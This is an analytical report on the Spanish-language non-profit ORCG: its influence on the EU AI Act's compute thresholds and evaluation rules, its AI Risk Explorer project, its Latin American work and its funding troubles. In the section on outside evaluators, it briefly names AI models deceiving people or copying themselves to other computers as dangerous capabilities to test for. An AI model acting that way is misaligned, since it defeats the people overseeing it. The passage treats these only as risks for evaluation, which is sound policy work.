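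ORCG saw two opportunities to influence the EU's new artificial intelligence rules through Spain. The first was Spain's presidency of the Council of the EU in the second half of 2023, when Spanish officials would represent the member governments and draft compromises. The second was a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out the rules under supervision before they have to obey them. ORCG hoped that other countries would copy what worked in the sandbox, and that companies outside Europe would follow EU rules to keep access to the EU market.

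The presidency proved a better opportunity for ORCG than the sandbox. Spain set up the sandbox by royal decree, and the law firm White & Case describes it as a way for participants to get guidance on applying the Act to high-risk AI systems, a category that includes tools for hiring or credit. ORCG cared most about the largest general-purpose models, which were unlikely to enter a Spanish trial because, as it acknowledged, Spain and Europe in general had few large training runs compared with the United States or China. In its recap of 2024, ORCG mentions contact with AESIA, Spain's agency for supervising AI, but no test of its own proposals.

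### The report on Spain

Riesgos Catastróficos Globales published *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management in Spain* in June 2023, just before Spain's presidency of the EU Council began. The paper divides the risks of AI into two groups. Adversarial risks have an identifiable culprit, which may be a government, a criminal or terrorist group, or an AI system pursuing a goal that its developers did not intend. The paper covers three of these risks: cyberattacks, the development of strategic technologies and the manipulation of users. Structural risks come from the wide use of AI and include lost jobs, inequality, bias, unreliable information and the automation of critical decisions. The most extreme example of such automation is in nuclear command. In 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight for a missile, and a human supervisor who waited for more evidence probably prevented an attack.

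The team made nine recommendations:

- Watch for the most advanced models by tracking the computing power that goes into them.
- Have outsiders audit those models, and strengthen companies' own checks on other high-risk systems.
- Organize red teaming, in which people play the part of attackers to find a system's weaknesses.
- Improve companies' systems for managing risk.
- Collect serious incidents in a database.
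- Keep the original developer responsible when other companies adapt its system.
- Prepare plans for withdrawing a harmful system.
- Apply the Act to foundation models, the large models on which other products are built.
- Draw up guidelines for military AI, which the Act leaves out.

The nine proposals address the adversarial risks much better than the structural ones, since none deals with lost jobs or inequality. They follow ORCG's principle of adapting proposals to local institutions. The team gave AESIA a role in six of them, although the government was still setting up the agency.

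The ideas came largely from the international AI safety community. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales cites an interview with the governance researcher Markus Anderljung for its proposal that developers register large models three months before selling them, and an interview with Risto Uuk for the value of outside audits. Uuk worked on EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, a much better-known non-profit that was lobbying on the same law. A month later, he and a colleague published the institute's recommendations for the negotiations in *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023), and ORCG cited these recommendations in its next paper.

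The Spanish edition from ORCG (2023) has a foreword, dated September, by Ibán García del Blanco, a Spanish member of the European Parliament from the Socialists and Democrats group. He called the report "an excellent step" towards informing people about the risks of AI. The foreword is good evidence that ORCG had reached someone in the Parliament while the talks were going on, but it does not commit him to writing the report's proposals into the law.

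### The compute threshold

In October ORCG addressed the negotiators directly. *RCG Position Paper* (Bas, 2023) made six proposals, each with a paragraph that the negotiators could copy into the Act. It proposed a separate category of "frontier models", which would face stricter rules than other foundation models. Regulators would at first identify these models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

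Compute is attractive to regulators because developers can measure it before anyone knows what a model can do, and because it is a fair predictor of ability. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes research showing that a model's errors tend to fall as compute rises, and that its capabilities tend to improve as its errors fall. To estimate total compute, an auditor can multiply the chips' combined peak speed by the training time and by the share of their capacity in use, usually 30 to 40%. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 300 trillion operations a second, running at 35% of capacity for 90 days, would perform about 8 × 10²⁴ operations.

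That hypothetical model would have been above the threshold in ORCG's position paper and just below the one in the adopted law:

| Text | Threshold (FLOP) | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| ORCG's report on Spain, June 2023 | 10²⁵ | Outside audits, red teaming and closer monitoring |
| ORCG's position paper, October 2023 | 10²⁴ | Independent evaluation and other duties for frontier models |
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10²⁶ | Reporting to the government |
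| ORCG's note on definitions, late 2023 | 10²⁴, set outside the law itself | Extra duties for "very capable" models |
| AI Act, as adopted in 2024 | 10²⁵ | A presumption of systemic risk, with extra duties |

The Act's figure of 10²⁵ matches the one ORCG published in June, but it is ten times the 10²⁴ ORCG asked for during the final talks. By ORCG's count, nine models were above 10²⁴ at the time, including Google's PaLM 2 and Anthropic's Claude 2, while only OpenAI's GPT-4 was above 10²⁵. Bas did not explain why he had lowered the figure since June.

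Bas's note, *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI*, followed soon after the American order. He advised against writing a numerical threshold into the law. He expected better algorithms and cheaper hardware to bring dangerous capabilities within reach of smaller budgets, which would be a reason to lower the threshold. But he also expected regulators to understand existing models better over time, which would be a reason to raise it. He wanted the Commission to set the threshold instead and keep it up to date.

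Lawmakers ended up between the two approaches. Article 51 of the Act, which appears with a short summary in DATUREX's *Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, sets a numerical threshold but lets the Commission change it. *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change it, the same reasons Bas had given for lowering the threshold. An annex to the Act also lists other signs of a powerful model, such as the number of tasks it can do, the tools it can use and how many users it has, all three of which are in Bas's note.

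This is the closest match between ORCG's work and the law, but Bas had taken most of these ideas from others and said so. He credits the tiered approach to Moës and Ryan, of the think tank The Future Society, and to Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament. He took the measure of users from an earlier EU law on digital services. The Parliament's draft already required developers to report their computing power and a future AI Office to issue guidance on what counts as a large training run. If negotiators were reading the same work as Bas, the final text could have looked much the same without his work.

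The timing also does little to support ORCG's case. The Spanish presidency circulated its own three-tier plan, with extra rules for "very capable" foundation models, before the talks of 24 October, according to the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023). Bas's position paper cites a web page of 11 October and does not mention the plan, which the press reported on 17 October. He probably finished the paper between those dates, too late to have inspired the plan, although ORCG might have discussed the idea with Spanish officials earlier.

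### Outside evaluators, the AI Office and open models

Bas also wanted independent experts to evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or copying themselves to other computers. Under the adopted Act, the developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, test it against attacks, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. But the developer may do the testing itself, so lawmakers left out the independence that Bas considered essential. The Parliament had already included evaluation in its draft, as ORCG acknowledged in June. Bas's clause is largely a stricter version of the Parliament's wording, which required only that independent experts be involved.

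ORCG's proposal for the AI Office was less successful. Bas wanted an independent body with its own legal personality, following a comparison of options by The Future Society. The Commission instead created the office within its own departments. ORCG's *Retrospective of our contribution to the EU AI Act* praised the new office as "a unique agency in the world" and did not mention that it lacked the independence Bas had asked for.

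ORCG got what it wanted on open models, which anyone can download and modify. The Act exempts their developers from some duties, but not if the model poses a systemic risk. Bas argued that testing matters even more for open models because the developer can't withdraw them after release. He also noted that the Council and Parliament drafts already covered these models, so on this point he was defending existing text. ORCG also wanted original developers to stay responsible for what others do with their models. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, shared this aim and asked negotiators to stop developers from escaping responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer.

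### How much influence ORCG had on the Act

In its theory of change, ORCG says it formulated several proposals that lawmakers adopted, but it does not name them. In the retrospective, which it wrote a few weeks later while the Act awaited its final vote, ORCG claims only to have contributed information to a formula under which developers' duties depend on criteria such as compute. The second claim is easier to believe. Several of ORCG's proposals resemble parts of the Act, but each had other supporters, and no negotiator seems to have publicly credited ORCG with any of them.

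Negotiations stalled on 10 November because Germany, France and Italy refused to accept tighter rules for foundation models (Bareis, 2023). ORCG was poorly placed to remove this obstacle, the main one in the talks. Its contacts were in Spain, and the Spanish presidency, like the Parliament, already supported a tiered approach, so ORCG was mostly supplying arguments to people who agreed with it. Such arguments can still be useful, because an official defending a threshold needs to know how to measure compute and which models a given threshold would cover. Bas answers both questions in a note of about eight pages.

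Sevilla's roles at both ORCG and Epoch make it harder to assign credit. He describes himself on his website as ORCG's director while also working at Epoch, whose estimates of training compute underlie all of ORCG's thresholds. The Commission's research service later published *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study of the Act's threshold. Its co-author J. Sevilla is almost certainly the same person. EU officials who wanted this expertise could get it from Epoch without going through ORCG.

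Some critics thought the tiered approach was a mistake. Hacker (2023), in a statement on the day of the political agreement, argued that rules on cybersecurity, content moderation and safety should apply to all foundation models. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch objected that the presidency's plan delayed monitoring for systemic risks until models became more powerful. Bas argued that a narrow category protects small developers and makes it reasonable to demand more of the few large ones. His lower threshold would have partly met AlgorithmWatch's objection, because it would have covered several models already in use. It would not have covered specialized systems for designing drugs or malware, which he admitted can be dangerous with far less compute.

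### Papers, supercomputers and the code of practice

ORCG's most general work on AI is a review of 36 studies that classify AI risks. The team combined them into one taxonomy of threats and how they arise. They concluded that researchers should pay more attention to emerging risks, connect present harms with future ones and examine how AI could lead to a catastrophe. The Colombian political science journal *Analecta Política* had accepted the article by the end of 2023. Other researchers have since built a public database of 1,612 risks from 65 classifications, so the review is now less useful as a catalogue. Its recommendation to study how AI could lead to a catastrophe has probably remained more useful, because a longer list of risks does not explain how any of them would unfold.

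A second paper, published in the journal *IberamIA*, assessed the AI Act itself. ORCG thought the Parliament's draft was a good start but vague and incomplete in places, and that the final law fixed many of these problems. A third paper, which ORCG had submitted to a journal in Bogotá by the end of 2024, examined how the United States has come to treat AI as a matter of national security. In it, ORCG favoured international cooperation on specific risks over competition between states. JorgeTorresC and colleagues also list a 2023 submission to the UN technology envoy's office about how to make global AI governance more democratic, but ORCG did not publish it.

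In its 2023 report on Spain, ORCG wanted EuroHPC, the body that runs the EU's public supercomputers, to refuse the largest allocations of computing time to AI projects with poor risk management. Its 2024 report, *Compute for Good*, focused more on what the supercomputers should be used for. ORCG recommended reserving public computing power for widely beneficial uses, safety research, model evaluations and a pilot of a "CERN for AI", a joint European laboratory modelled on the one for particle physics. This was more practical for Europe than tracking advanced chips, because EuroHPC already controls who uses its machines. ORCG reported contact with EuroHPC in 2024 but no change in its policy.

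ORCG also took part in drafting the code of practice for general-purpose AI, with funding from Longview. The Act sets out developers' duties in broad terms, and the code explains in more detail how they can comply. Nearly a thousand people and organizations joined the process, which ran from autumn 2024 until the code came out in July 2025. ORCG says it belonged to several working groups, but it does not identify any passage that it proposed or changed. Because so many others took part, its membership alone is weak evidence that it influenced the code.

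The final code asks developers of the riskiest models to bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions, which is close to what Bas had wanted in the Act. Many larger groups wanted it too. Bas had also proposed that developers assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy, but a draft of the code made this voluntary. Some of the lawmakers who had negotiated the Act protested, though it is unclear whether ORCG joined them.

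### AI Risk Explorer

ORCG's largest AI project on record is AI Risk Explorer, the Open Philanthropy-funded website on AI risk scenarios. A scenario explains step by step how harm might occur. ORCG had reviewed 36 studies and found this kind of work lacking. For example, a useful entry might explain how criminals could use a model in a cyberattack, what evidence there is that current models can help them, and which safeguards would stop them.

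ORCG has given few details of how it would choose the scenarios or judge the evidence. At a Cambridge conference in 2024, it presented a poster on a framework for assessing AI risk with forecasts. ORCG does not connect this framework to the website, but if it uses the same approach there, the site may include probabilities as well as descriptions. Officials would find the probabilities helpful only if ORCG also explained who had made the forecasts and how accurate their earlier ones were.

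The launch date, the number of users and the site's current state are unclear. The grant would have run out around October 2026, so by December 2026 the project needed new money, unless it had some left over or had already ended. It is also unclear whether the website is still part of ORCG. Bas's EA Forum profile still listed him as ORCG's AI Policy Lead in May 2026, which suggests that the AI programme had not moved to another organization. But the profile may have been out of date, since his latest post there was the emergency appeal of April 2025.

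This project needs regular updates more than anything else ORCG has made. In June 2023 the team could name the only model in the world trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but that statement was soon out of date. An official who relied on a description of AI risks from early 2025 would now be seriously misinformed, so the site is of little use unless someone maintains it. The best evidence of its success would be officials citing it to explain a decision.

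Apart from the code of practice, there is little public sign of what ORCG's AI programme has produced since the start of 2025. In their November 2024 appeal, JorgeTorresC and colleagues expected the programme to have "even greater impact" the following year, and it had the money to continue.

### The case for Latin America

Most of this work was about Europe, but ORCG also argued that Latin America could become important in governing AI. In a 2024 article, it gave five reasons: the region might attract companies that provide computing power, has a strong diplomatic tradition, could face risks from AI that affect whole societies, has plenty of technical talent, and could pass influential laws.

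Diplomacy is the most convincing of the five because it has a recent example. In February 2023, nearly every country in Latin America and the Caribbean signed a statement in Belén, Costa Rica, calling for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Later that year, Costa Rica, Ecuador and Mexico were among the sponsors of the first UN General Assembly resolution on the subject. ORCG cites both as evidence of the region's leadership but does not claim to have contributed to either. Most of ORCG's AI work is about advanced general-purpose models, which are a different problem from autonomous weapons.

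The argument about computing power depends on what gets built. A country with large data centres could set conditions on permits and electricity, but the companies could build elsewhere. The region's technical talent is a good reason to train people there, although many of the best may leave for jobs in the United States or Europe.

The argument about influential laws is weaker, partly because of ORCG's own findings. In another 2024 note, on AI regulation in Latin America, ORCG listed foreign influence and laws with stricter rules for riskier uses among the main trends. It also found that countries had trouble applying this risk-based approach and creating strong institutions. These findings suggest that the region was mostly adopting ideas from elsewhere. A large country such as Brazil could still affect how companies behave, and ORCG might use its experience with the AI Act to help governments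 adapt European rules to smaller budgets.

ORCG had done little AI work on Latin America by the end of 2024. Of the nine AI publications in its recap of that year, four are about the EU, three are general or about the United States, and two, both short, are about Latin America. Its main AI publications of 2023 were about Spain and the EU. ORCG reports no AI project with a Latin American government, even though Open Philanthropy's first grant was for work in both regions. The region did gain some expertise, since several staff were Latin American and some papers went to journals in Colombia.

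## Keeping programmes alive when funders pay mainly for AI

ORCG's AI programme had funding for another year, but its other programmes were running out of money. In November 2024 JorgeTorresC and colleagues asked readers of the EA Forum to fund six projects on pandemics, food and disaster planning, at a total cost of $280,000 to $435,000. They wrote that without new donations, most of the work they hoped to do on these subjects in 2025 would probably not go ahead. They can't have raised much, because on 30 April 2025 ORCG warned that it might end all its work outside AI, and gave itself a month to raise at least $55,000.

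### From six projects to three

The April appeal had three projects, each of which grew out of something in the November one:

| Subject | November 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OECD framework on emerging critical risks | Handbook for governments, $100,000–150,000 | Direct work with governments, $60,000–250,000 |
| Food in Brazil after a loss of sunlight | Report, $40,000–60,000 | Report, policy briefs and advocacy, $50,000–85,000 |
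| Biosecurity training | Paper on training needs for the Biological Weapons Convention, $35,000–60,000 | Workshop in Mexico, $38,000–78,000 |
| Food in Argentina after a loss of sunlight | Exercise with officials, $55,000–85,000 | None |
| Mexican hospitals' response to Covid-19 | Study of their protocols, $25,000–40,000 | None |
| Pandemics and the North American trade agreement | Report, $25,000–40,000 | None |
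| Total | $280,000–435,000 | $148,000–413,000 |

The OECD project improved the most. ORCG had first offered a step-by-step guide that any government could use. By April it was working with the OECD delegations of Spain, Colombia, Chile and Costa Rica, and wanted to help them run foresight workshops and simulation exercises and write plans. This is closer to the implementation step in ORCG's theory of change than a guide would be. The project's wide price range presumably depends on how many countries took part and how much each one did.

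ORCG believed the Brazilian government was open to adding global catastrophes to its national risk-management plan, and wanted the plan to cover a loss of sunlight and how to respond to it. Grilo's ranking had put Brazil first in Latin America two years earlier, and JorgeTorresC and colleagues now thought that preparing Brazil could save hundreds of millions of lives in the region. But ORCG did not name any Brazilian official or agency that had shown interest, whereas in Argentina it had a signed foreword from the head of the risk-management system.

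ORCG overstated the case for its Mexican workshop. It planned to run the workshop with a partner it identified only as IBSEN, teach people to spot biological threats and map local risks, and publish free training materials. These were sensible aims for $38,000. But ORCG also expected the workshop to reduce laboratory accidents, speed up outbreak detection, counter bioterrorism and set a standard for the region, which was far too much to expect of one course.

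The list no longer included Argentina, where ORCG had come closest to changing a national plan. The November project would have taken the country's decision-makers through a hypothetical loss of sunlight, which ORCG's tabletop exercise earlier in 2024 had probably not done.

The $55,000 target would have covered the cheapest version of either the Brazilian project or the Mexican workshop, but not both, and it was below the minimum for the OECD work. ORCG said it wanted to find out whether there was "enough demand from funders" to justify continuing, so the target was partly a test. At ORCG's late 2023 rate of spending, the money would have paid for the whole team for less than four months, and a donor could reasonably have wondered whether ORCG would make the same appeal again by the autumn.

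ORCG also changed its argument between the two appeals. In November JorgeTorresC and colleagues wrote that the boom in funding for AI safety "risks overshadowing other equally important areas". In April ORCG argued that rapid progress in AI made work on other risks more urgent, because it could raise international tensions, weaken nuclear deterrence, speed up the design of biological weapons and help people attack infrastructure. This argument is reasonable, since a nuclear war would ruin harvests whether or not AI had helped to cause it, and it is also what one would expect from a group whose most likely donors cared mostly about AI.

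### What happened after April 2025

ORCG has not said how much its April 2025 emergency appeal raised, although it added a note with the total to its August 2023 appeal. It probably fell short of its target this time, since it would have had good reason to announce a success.

Readers of the EA Forum upvoted both posts but did not discuss them there. The April post had 69 points from readers' votes and no comments a year later. The November post had 48 points, and its only comment was an automatic summary by the forum's software. Readers may still have given privately, and private gifts had kept the first team going in 2023. But the April appeal also asked for feedback and the names of other funders, and nobody offered either in public.

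ORCG has not announced that it closed any programme, nor has it reported starting any of the three projects. Its work on food, disease and disaster planning most likely stopped, or shrank to what staff could do unpaid or with partners, but there is no direct evidence for this.

At least one of the original seven staff seems to have moved on. In 2025 Mónica Ulloa, who had worked on all of ORCG's subjects, switched from catastrophic risk in general to AI and began writing for a new organization. It is unclear whether Ulloa left ORCG completely or whether the shortage of money was the reason. The EA Forum still listed Ulloa as a policy transfer professional at ORCG in June 2026, about ten months after the first articles for the new organization. People often forget to update such pages, so Bas's page is weak evidence that he stayed.

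There is no public information on whether Torres, García, Tinoco or Michelle Bruno stayed. Bruno, whose name is on the April appeal, had co-written the Guatemala report in 2023.

ORCG's output after the appeal is just as hard to trace. It had published recaps on the forum in December 2023 and December 2024, both co-authored by Bas, but his page listed none for 2025. ORCG had also promised a book with the National Autonomous University of Mexico, following their joint conference on catastrophic risk, but it is unclear whether it came out.

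ORCG's legal status in 2026 is unknown too. The donation page of Riesgos Catastróficos Globales names its fiscal sponsor but has no date. A charity normally has to file papers when it closes, but a sponsored project can stop without filing any, and the sponsor's own filings may not mention it. ORCG could therefore have closed, continued on a small scale or founded its own charity in Spain or Latin America without leaving an easily found record.

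### How dependence can change an agenda

A funder can change what an organization works on without giving it any instructions. Open Philanthropy and Longview are known to have funded ORCG's work in 2024, and both paid for work on AI. When a group has two large funders, losing either would seriously hurt its budget, so it has a strong reason to start planning the next year with projects they are likely to renew.

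Approaching more funders helps less if they think alike. Suppose an applicant asks five funders and each has a 20% chance of saying yes. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one agrees is 67%. If they all rely on the same reasoning and the same few advisers, it could be as low as 20%. ORCG's position was probably somewhere in between. It published both appeals on the forum where its existing donors read its work, and it addressed the second to "funders in EA". Its personal ties to funders had helped it get a hearing, but they also kept it going back to people with similar views on what mattered.

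Earmarked grants affect what an organization is good at. Staff with AI money learn the subject, write papers on it and meet officials who work on it, so a year later the group's strongest application is for more AI work. Meanwhile, its contacts in other fields weaken. In Argentina, ORCG would have had to start again with a new government even if it had had the money. ORCG trained generalists who could move between risks, and a generalist whose programme has no budget will naturally consider moving to one that does.

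Short grants make slow work harder. Argentina took nearly three years from inviting ORCG's proposals to approving a disaster plan, but the August 2023 appeal paid for only six months. A team that may not exist in six months will tend to choose work it can finish by then, which is probably one reason so much of ORCG's non-AI output in 2024 was short notes. ORCG also needed to keep staff on to follow up its briefs with officials.

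The lack of a reserve made all of this worse. A group with six months of savings can let one grant end while it looks for the next or waits for a slow funder, but ORCG had to settle the future of three programmes in a month. It could not easily have saved money from its AI grants, because earmarked funds usually can't go into a reserve.

### Whether AI was simply the better opportunity

Another possible explanation for the narrowing of ORCG's work is that AI offered the best openings, and ORCG would have concentrated on it anyway. The early history partly supports this. In December 2022, more than a year before the first AI grant, Riesgos Catastróficos Globales named Spain's role as a testing ground for AI rules as one of three promising subjects. ORCG then wrote its report on Spain and its position paper on the AI Act while funded by unrestricted donations rather than grants for AI work.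 The AI negotiations gave it a real deadline, and it had a founder with unusual expertise in measuring computing power.

Funders may also have been responding to the same openings. Longview, for example, supported ORCG's work on the EU's code of practice after the opportunity arose, so it would be wrong to say that the funder had distorted anything.

But the explanation fits 2023 much better than 2025. The first team started with three months of unrestricted money. Sevilla and colleagues chose to spend it on food during a nuclear winter, and told donors that more money would let them expand to AI and disease. Two years later ORCG was again short of money, and this time AI was the programme that survived. Events may explain some of the difference, since AI had become more urgent and the Argentine officials who had welcomed ORCG were gone. Still, ORCG believed in April 2025 that it had good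 openings in Brazil and with four OECD delegations. It was prepared to abandon them because nobody was paying for them, and it would not have issued an emergency appeal for work it already considered less promising.

Some of the AI work also depended less on opportunities specific to the region. By the time Open Philanthropy's first grant arrived, Spain's presidency of the Council of the EU was over and negotiators had agreed on the AI Act. AI Risk Explorer is a website that officials anywhere could use, and a team in London or San Francisco could have built it. In its theory of change, ORCG argues that most global risks can begin anywhere, so every region has to help prevent them. That argument fits epidemics much better than advanced AI, so it gave the least support to the AI programme, which was the one with secure funding.

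ORCG's output shifted towards AI less than its income did. One of the four large reports it had published by January 2024 was mainly about AI. Its 2024 recap lists 17 reports, papers, briefs and notes, and nine of them, just over half, are about AI. Funding for AI work made up at least two-thirds of ORCG's likely income over the two years. The staff evidently kept doing other work with very little money for it, perhaps using what remained of the 2023 donations, small gifts or their own time.

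The openings therefore explain well enough why ORCG began working on AI, but because of its funding, AI was the only programme it could be sure of keeping by 2025. If ORCG had received an unrestricted grant of $100,000 that year and put it all into AI, the case that its focus depended on funders would look much weaker.

### The criticism of concentrated funding and the funders' case

In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff describe how a similar concentration arose across the field of AI risk. Open Philanthropy started its AI risk programme in 2016, quickly became the main grantmaker and had given $330 million by 2023. It paid for training, conferences, fellowships, academic research and new organizations, which let it "express its strategic preferences and ideology through numerous channels". Open Philanthropy rapidly increased its grants for AI policy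 after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. ORCG hired its first team during this increase.

Campos and Schiff trace the sector to a few small, overlapping communities with a strong shared culture. They hold this partly responsible for the charge that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", a phrase Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson used in 2023. The charge is more about who works on AI risk than how grants are distributed, but the two are connected because researchers with different assumptions have fewer ways to stay in the field if most of the money comes from one place.

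The chapter's more serious point is that funders of work on catastrophic risks get little feedback. A funder of malaria nets can count deaths. Catastrophes are so rare that funders can't learn from a series of successes and failures, and if nothing goes wrong they can't tell whether a grant helped. They have to use indirect signs of success, and Campos and Schiff observe that the choice of signs often depends on the funder's initial strategic views. A mistaken view can therefore last a long time. When one funder dominates, most of the groups it supports also adopt its mistakes.

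Their best example is Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Critics say the money helped OpenAI grow and so sped up a dangerous technology. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant gave a safety-minded funder some say in the company. The disagreement depends on what would have happened without the grant, which nobody can observe. If funders can't tell whether their own large grant did good or harm, they should not be very confident that the next dollar for AI will do more good than a dollar for food security in Brazil.

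That is a good argument for spreading some money across risks, but it doesn't show that ORCG's food and disease projects deserved it. A funder can be uncertain about every risk and still think AI is the largest danger. JorgeTorresC and colleagues called the other areas equally important without offering an estimate, and many donors in the movement would have disagreed. Grilo had already published estimates for food in 145 countries, so ORCG could have made at least a rough comparison.

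Specializing has practical advantages too. Campos and Schiff write that early funders of AI risk work had no established degrees, university programmes or track records to go by, so they had to judge people and ideas for themselves. A grantmaker who works on one subject for years gets better at this. The same person would struggle to assess a plan for feeding Brazil without sunlight, and checking it properly might cost a large part of a $50,000 grant. Also, when interest in AI suddenly grew, few people could advise governments on it, and ORCG's Bas was one of them.

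Specialization causes trouble when too many funders choose the same specialty. ORCG's food project, for instance, did not fit the categories that the large funders had chosen. Even if each funder's choice is defensible, together these choices can leave a small organization with only one viable programme. Without specialized AI money, however, ORCG might not have survived 2024.

### Other sources of income

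The obvious alternative was to ask the institutions that would benefit to pay. By the end of 2024 ORCG reported dealings with the OECD, Mexico's social security institute, two Mexican universities and the Organization of Ibero-American States, a Madrid-based body that works on education and science. Four governments were involved in its OECD project. Yet ORCG asked private donors to fund nearly all of this work, apparently because its partners would not or could not. The Mexican hospital study had the support of the body that ran the institute's laboratories in north-east Mexico, but ORCG still needed at least $25,000 from donors. Institutions may welcome free help that they would not pay for, so even a small contribution from them would have been useful evidence of demand.

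Governments buy this kind of work, as Madrid's city hall did for its emergency plan. To take on such a contract, a small group needs a legal entity that can bid, a record of similar work and enough cash to wait for payment. Budgets are annual, so an official who likes an idea in April may have no money for it until the next year. A change of government can end the arrangement, as ORCG's experience in Argentina suggests. An organization that depends on a ministry's contracts will also find it harder to publicly criticize the ministry for neglecting a risk.

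Multilateral bodies would have suited ORCG's regional approach better. The OECD funds many projects through extra contributions from member governments, so one of the four delegations could in principle have paid for the work on emerging risks. The Inter-American Development Bank gives grants for technical advice on disasters, though normally at a government's request. In both cases ORCG would first have needed a government official to sponsor the project, and then approval from the multilateral body. The whole process could easily take a year or more. The Organization of Ibero-American States might have been a good partner for biosecurity training, since it covers the Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking countries and already works on education.

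The EU's research programme, Horizon Europe, offers far larger sums. It usually requires a consortium of at least three organizations in three different countries, and it publishes its topics in advance, so applicants have to fit their projects to a call. The European Commission allows about eight months between the deadline and a signed grant, on top of the time needed to find partners and write the proposal. At its 2023 rate of spending, ORCG would have spent roughly $120,000 during those eight months. It would also have needed an eligible legal entity, which would have been awkward because it was a project of a Maryland trust. A Spanish university could have led the bid with ORCG as a junior partner. European money would probably have pulled ORCG towards European priorities, including AI.

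Universities were more likely to host ORCG than to fund it. The National Autonomous University of Mexico could offer rooms, students, academic standing and co-authors. But public research grants generally go to university staff, often people with doctorates, and most of ORCG's first team had worked in government, management or applied research. Becoming a university centre would have made the organization more stable and let it train young researchers, which the Manifund reviewer had considered one of its most promising benefits. It would also have given staff more reason to publish journal articles than to visit ministries.

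ORCG has not named any Latin American foundation or company among its funders. Most donors in Mexico City or São Paulo would want to give to a charity registered in their own country. Many of the region's large foundations run their own programmes in education, health or poverty, and a request to fund work on nuclear winter would seem strange to them. Biosecurity training and disease surveillance would be easier to explain, especially after Covid-19. Food and farming companies have a direct interest in surviving a harvest failure, but they would be risky sponsors for a group whose most important proposal for Argentina was to stop breeding animals for meat.

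Course fees would not have raised much either, since the biosafety professionals in ORCG's survey named lack of money as one of their main problems. Small online donors attach the fewest conditions, but ORCG would have needed 220 gifts of $250 to reach its April target, and a similar number again within a few months.

None of these sources could have produced $55,000 in a month. To use them, ORCG would have had to start applying in 2023 or early 2024, when its few staff were busy with reports and it relied on faster donors to fund its next six months. More modestly, ORCG could have added a charge for general costs to each AI grant, where the funder allowed it. A 10% charge on the two Open Philanthropy grants would have raised about $32,000 before the sponsor's own fee. That would not quite have covered the Mexican workshop, but it could have paid someone to look for other funding for more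 than a year at ORCG's advertised salary of $2,000 a month.

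## Judging what a small regional organization can achieve

Anyone who considered rescuing ORCG's food and disease programmes in 2025 had to judge them mainly from ORCG's own accounts. The yearly recaps are good lists of reports and meetings, but they are much less help to a donor who wants to know what changed and whether ORCG changed it. An outsider can get part of the way by asking five questions about each claim:

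1. What exactly does the organization claim to have changed, and what would prove it wrong?
2. Does a document from outside the organization confirm the change?
3. Who else was pushing for the same thing?
4. Did the change survive the next election, budget or revision?
5. What did it cost, and what else could that money have done?

In its theory of change, ORCG counted its contribution to Argentina's disaster plan, a chapter, as concrete impact, although the government had not yet adopted a plan. A claim to have "contributed" to something is almost impossible to disprove. An evaluator should restate it so that it can be proved false, for example as "the adopted plan covers a loss of sunlight and makes an office responsible for it".

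That version failed, because the adopted plan leaves the subject out. The absence of ORCG's name is much weaker evidence, because Argentina's plan credits more than seventy participants, including universities and civil-society groups, without listing them. Argentina has a freedom-of-information law, so anyone could request the commission's working manual and the record of the 7 August 2025 meeting where, according to the Ministerio de Seguridad Nacional, the national risk council met to hear the plan. These papers might show whether any draft included the chapter.

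ORCG had almost no rivals on this subject in Argentina. The foreword to ORCG's *Food Security in Argentina* dates the public consultation on the plan to the end of 2022, and the plan still did not cover a loss of sunlight the following June. If the chapter had survived, ORCG and ALLFED would have deserved most of the credit. The rules ORCG wanted in the AI Act have lasted, but so many other people had asked for them that ORCG's share of the credit may be close to zero.

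The attempt in Argentina was at least cheap. The team wrote its report in about two months, at $10,000 to $12,000 a month, so ORCG probably spent less than $25,000 on it before starting on the chapter. That figure excludes the board members' time and ALLFED's modelling, so a group without such help would pay considerably more to do the same elsewhere.

### How far each programme got

ORCG's path to a policy has five steps: agenda, understanding, formal policy, implementation and transfer to other countries. For each programme, the table shows the highest step ORCG claims to have reached and the highest step supported by evidence from outside the organization.

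| Programme | By ORCG's account | By outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot in Spain | Agenda: an agreement with Madrid's city hall | None |
| Food in Argentina | Formal policy, in part: a chapter in a commission's manual | Agenda: an official's signed foreword |
| Disease | Agenda: contact with Mexico's social security institute | None |
| Disaster planning | Agenda: work with four OECD delegations | None |
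| EU AI Act | Formal policy: lawmakers adopted several proposals | Agenda: a lawmaker's signed foreword |
| EU code of practice for AI | Formal policy, in part: a place in several working groups | None |
| AI Risk Explorer | None claimed; it aims at understanding | None |

There is no outside evidence for any step beyond the agenda step, and only two programmes have outside evidence for that one. Even this evidence is not entirely independent, because ORCG printed both forewords in its own reports. The Madrid agreement isn't outside evidence, because Riesgos Catastróficos Globales is the only source for it.

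A programme marked "None" may still have achieved something, since officials rarely publish notes of their meetings with small organizations. Some of the gaps would be easy to fill. ORCG's theory of change lists 44 high-containment laboratories in Latin America (37 at biosafety level 3, four at level 3+ and three at level 4). Someone could ask the health ministries of the countries that have them whether anyone there has used ORCG's map.

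The steps are also hard to compare across programmes, because ORCG joined the AI Act process at the formal stage but had to introduce its subject from scratch in Argentina. La Ruffa's foreword was probably harder to get than a place in a drafting process that admitted nearly a thousand participants.

### Later traces in Argentina

The adopted Argentine plan does cover one of ORCG's subjects, pandemics. It lists them among the hazards of every region, and officials set a goal of writing health protocols for them. But Covid-19 is enough to explain this, and ORCG's own disease report was about Guatemala.

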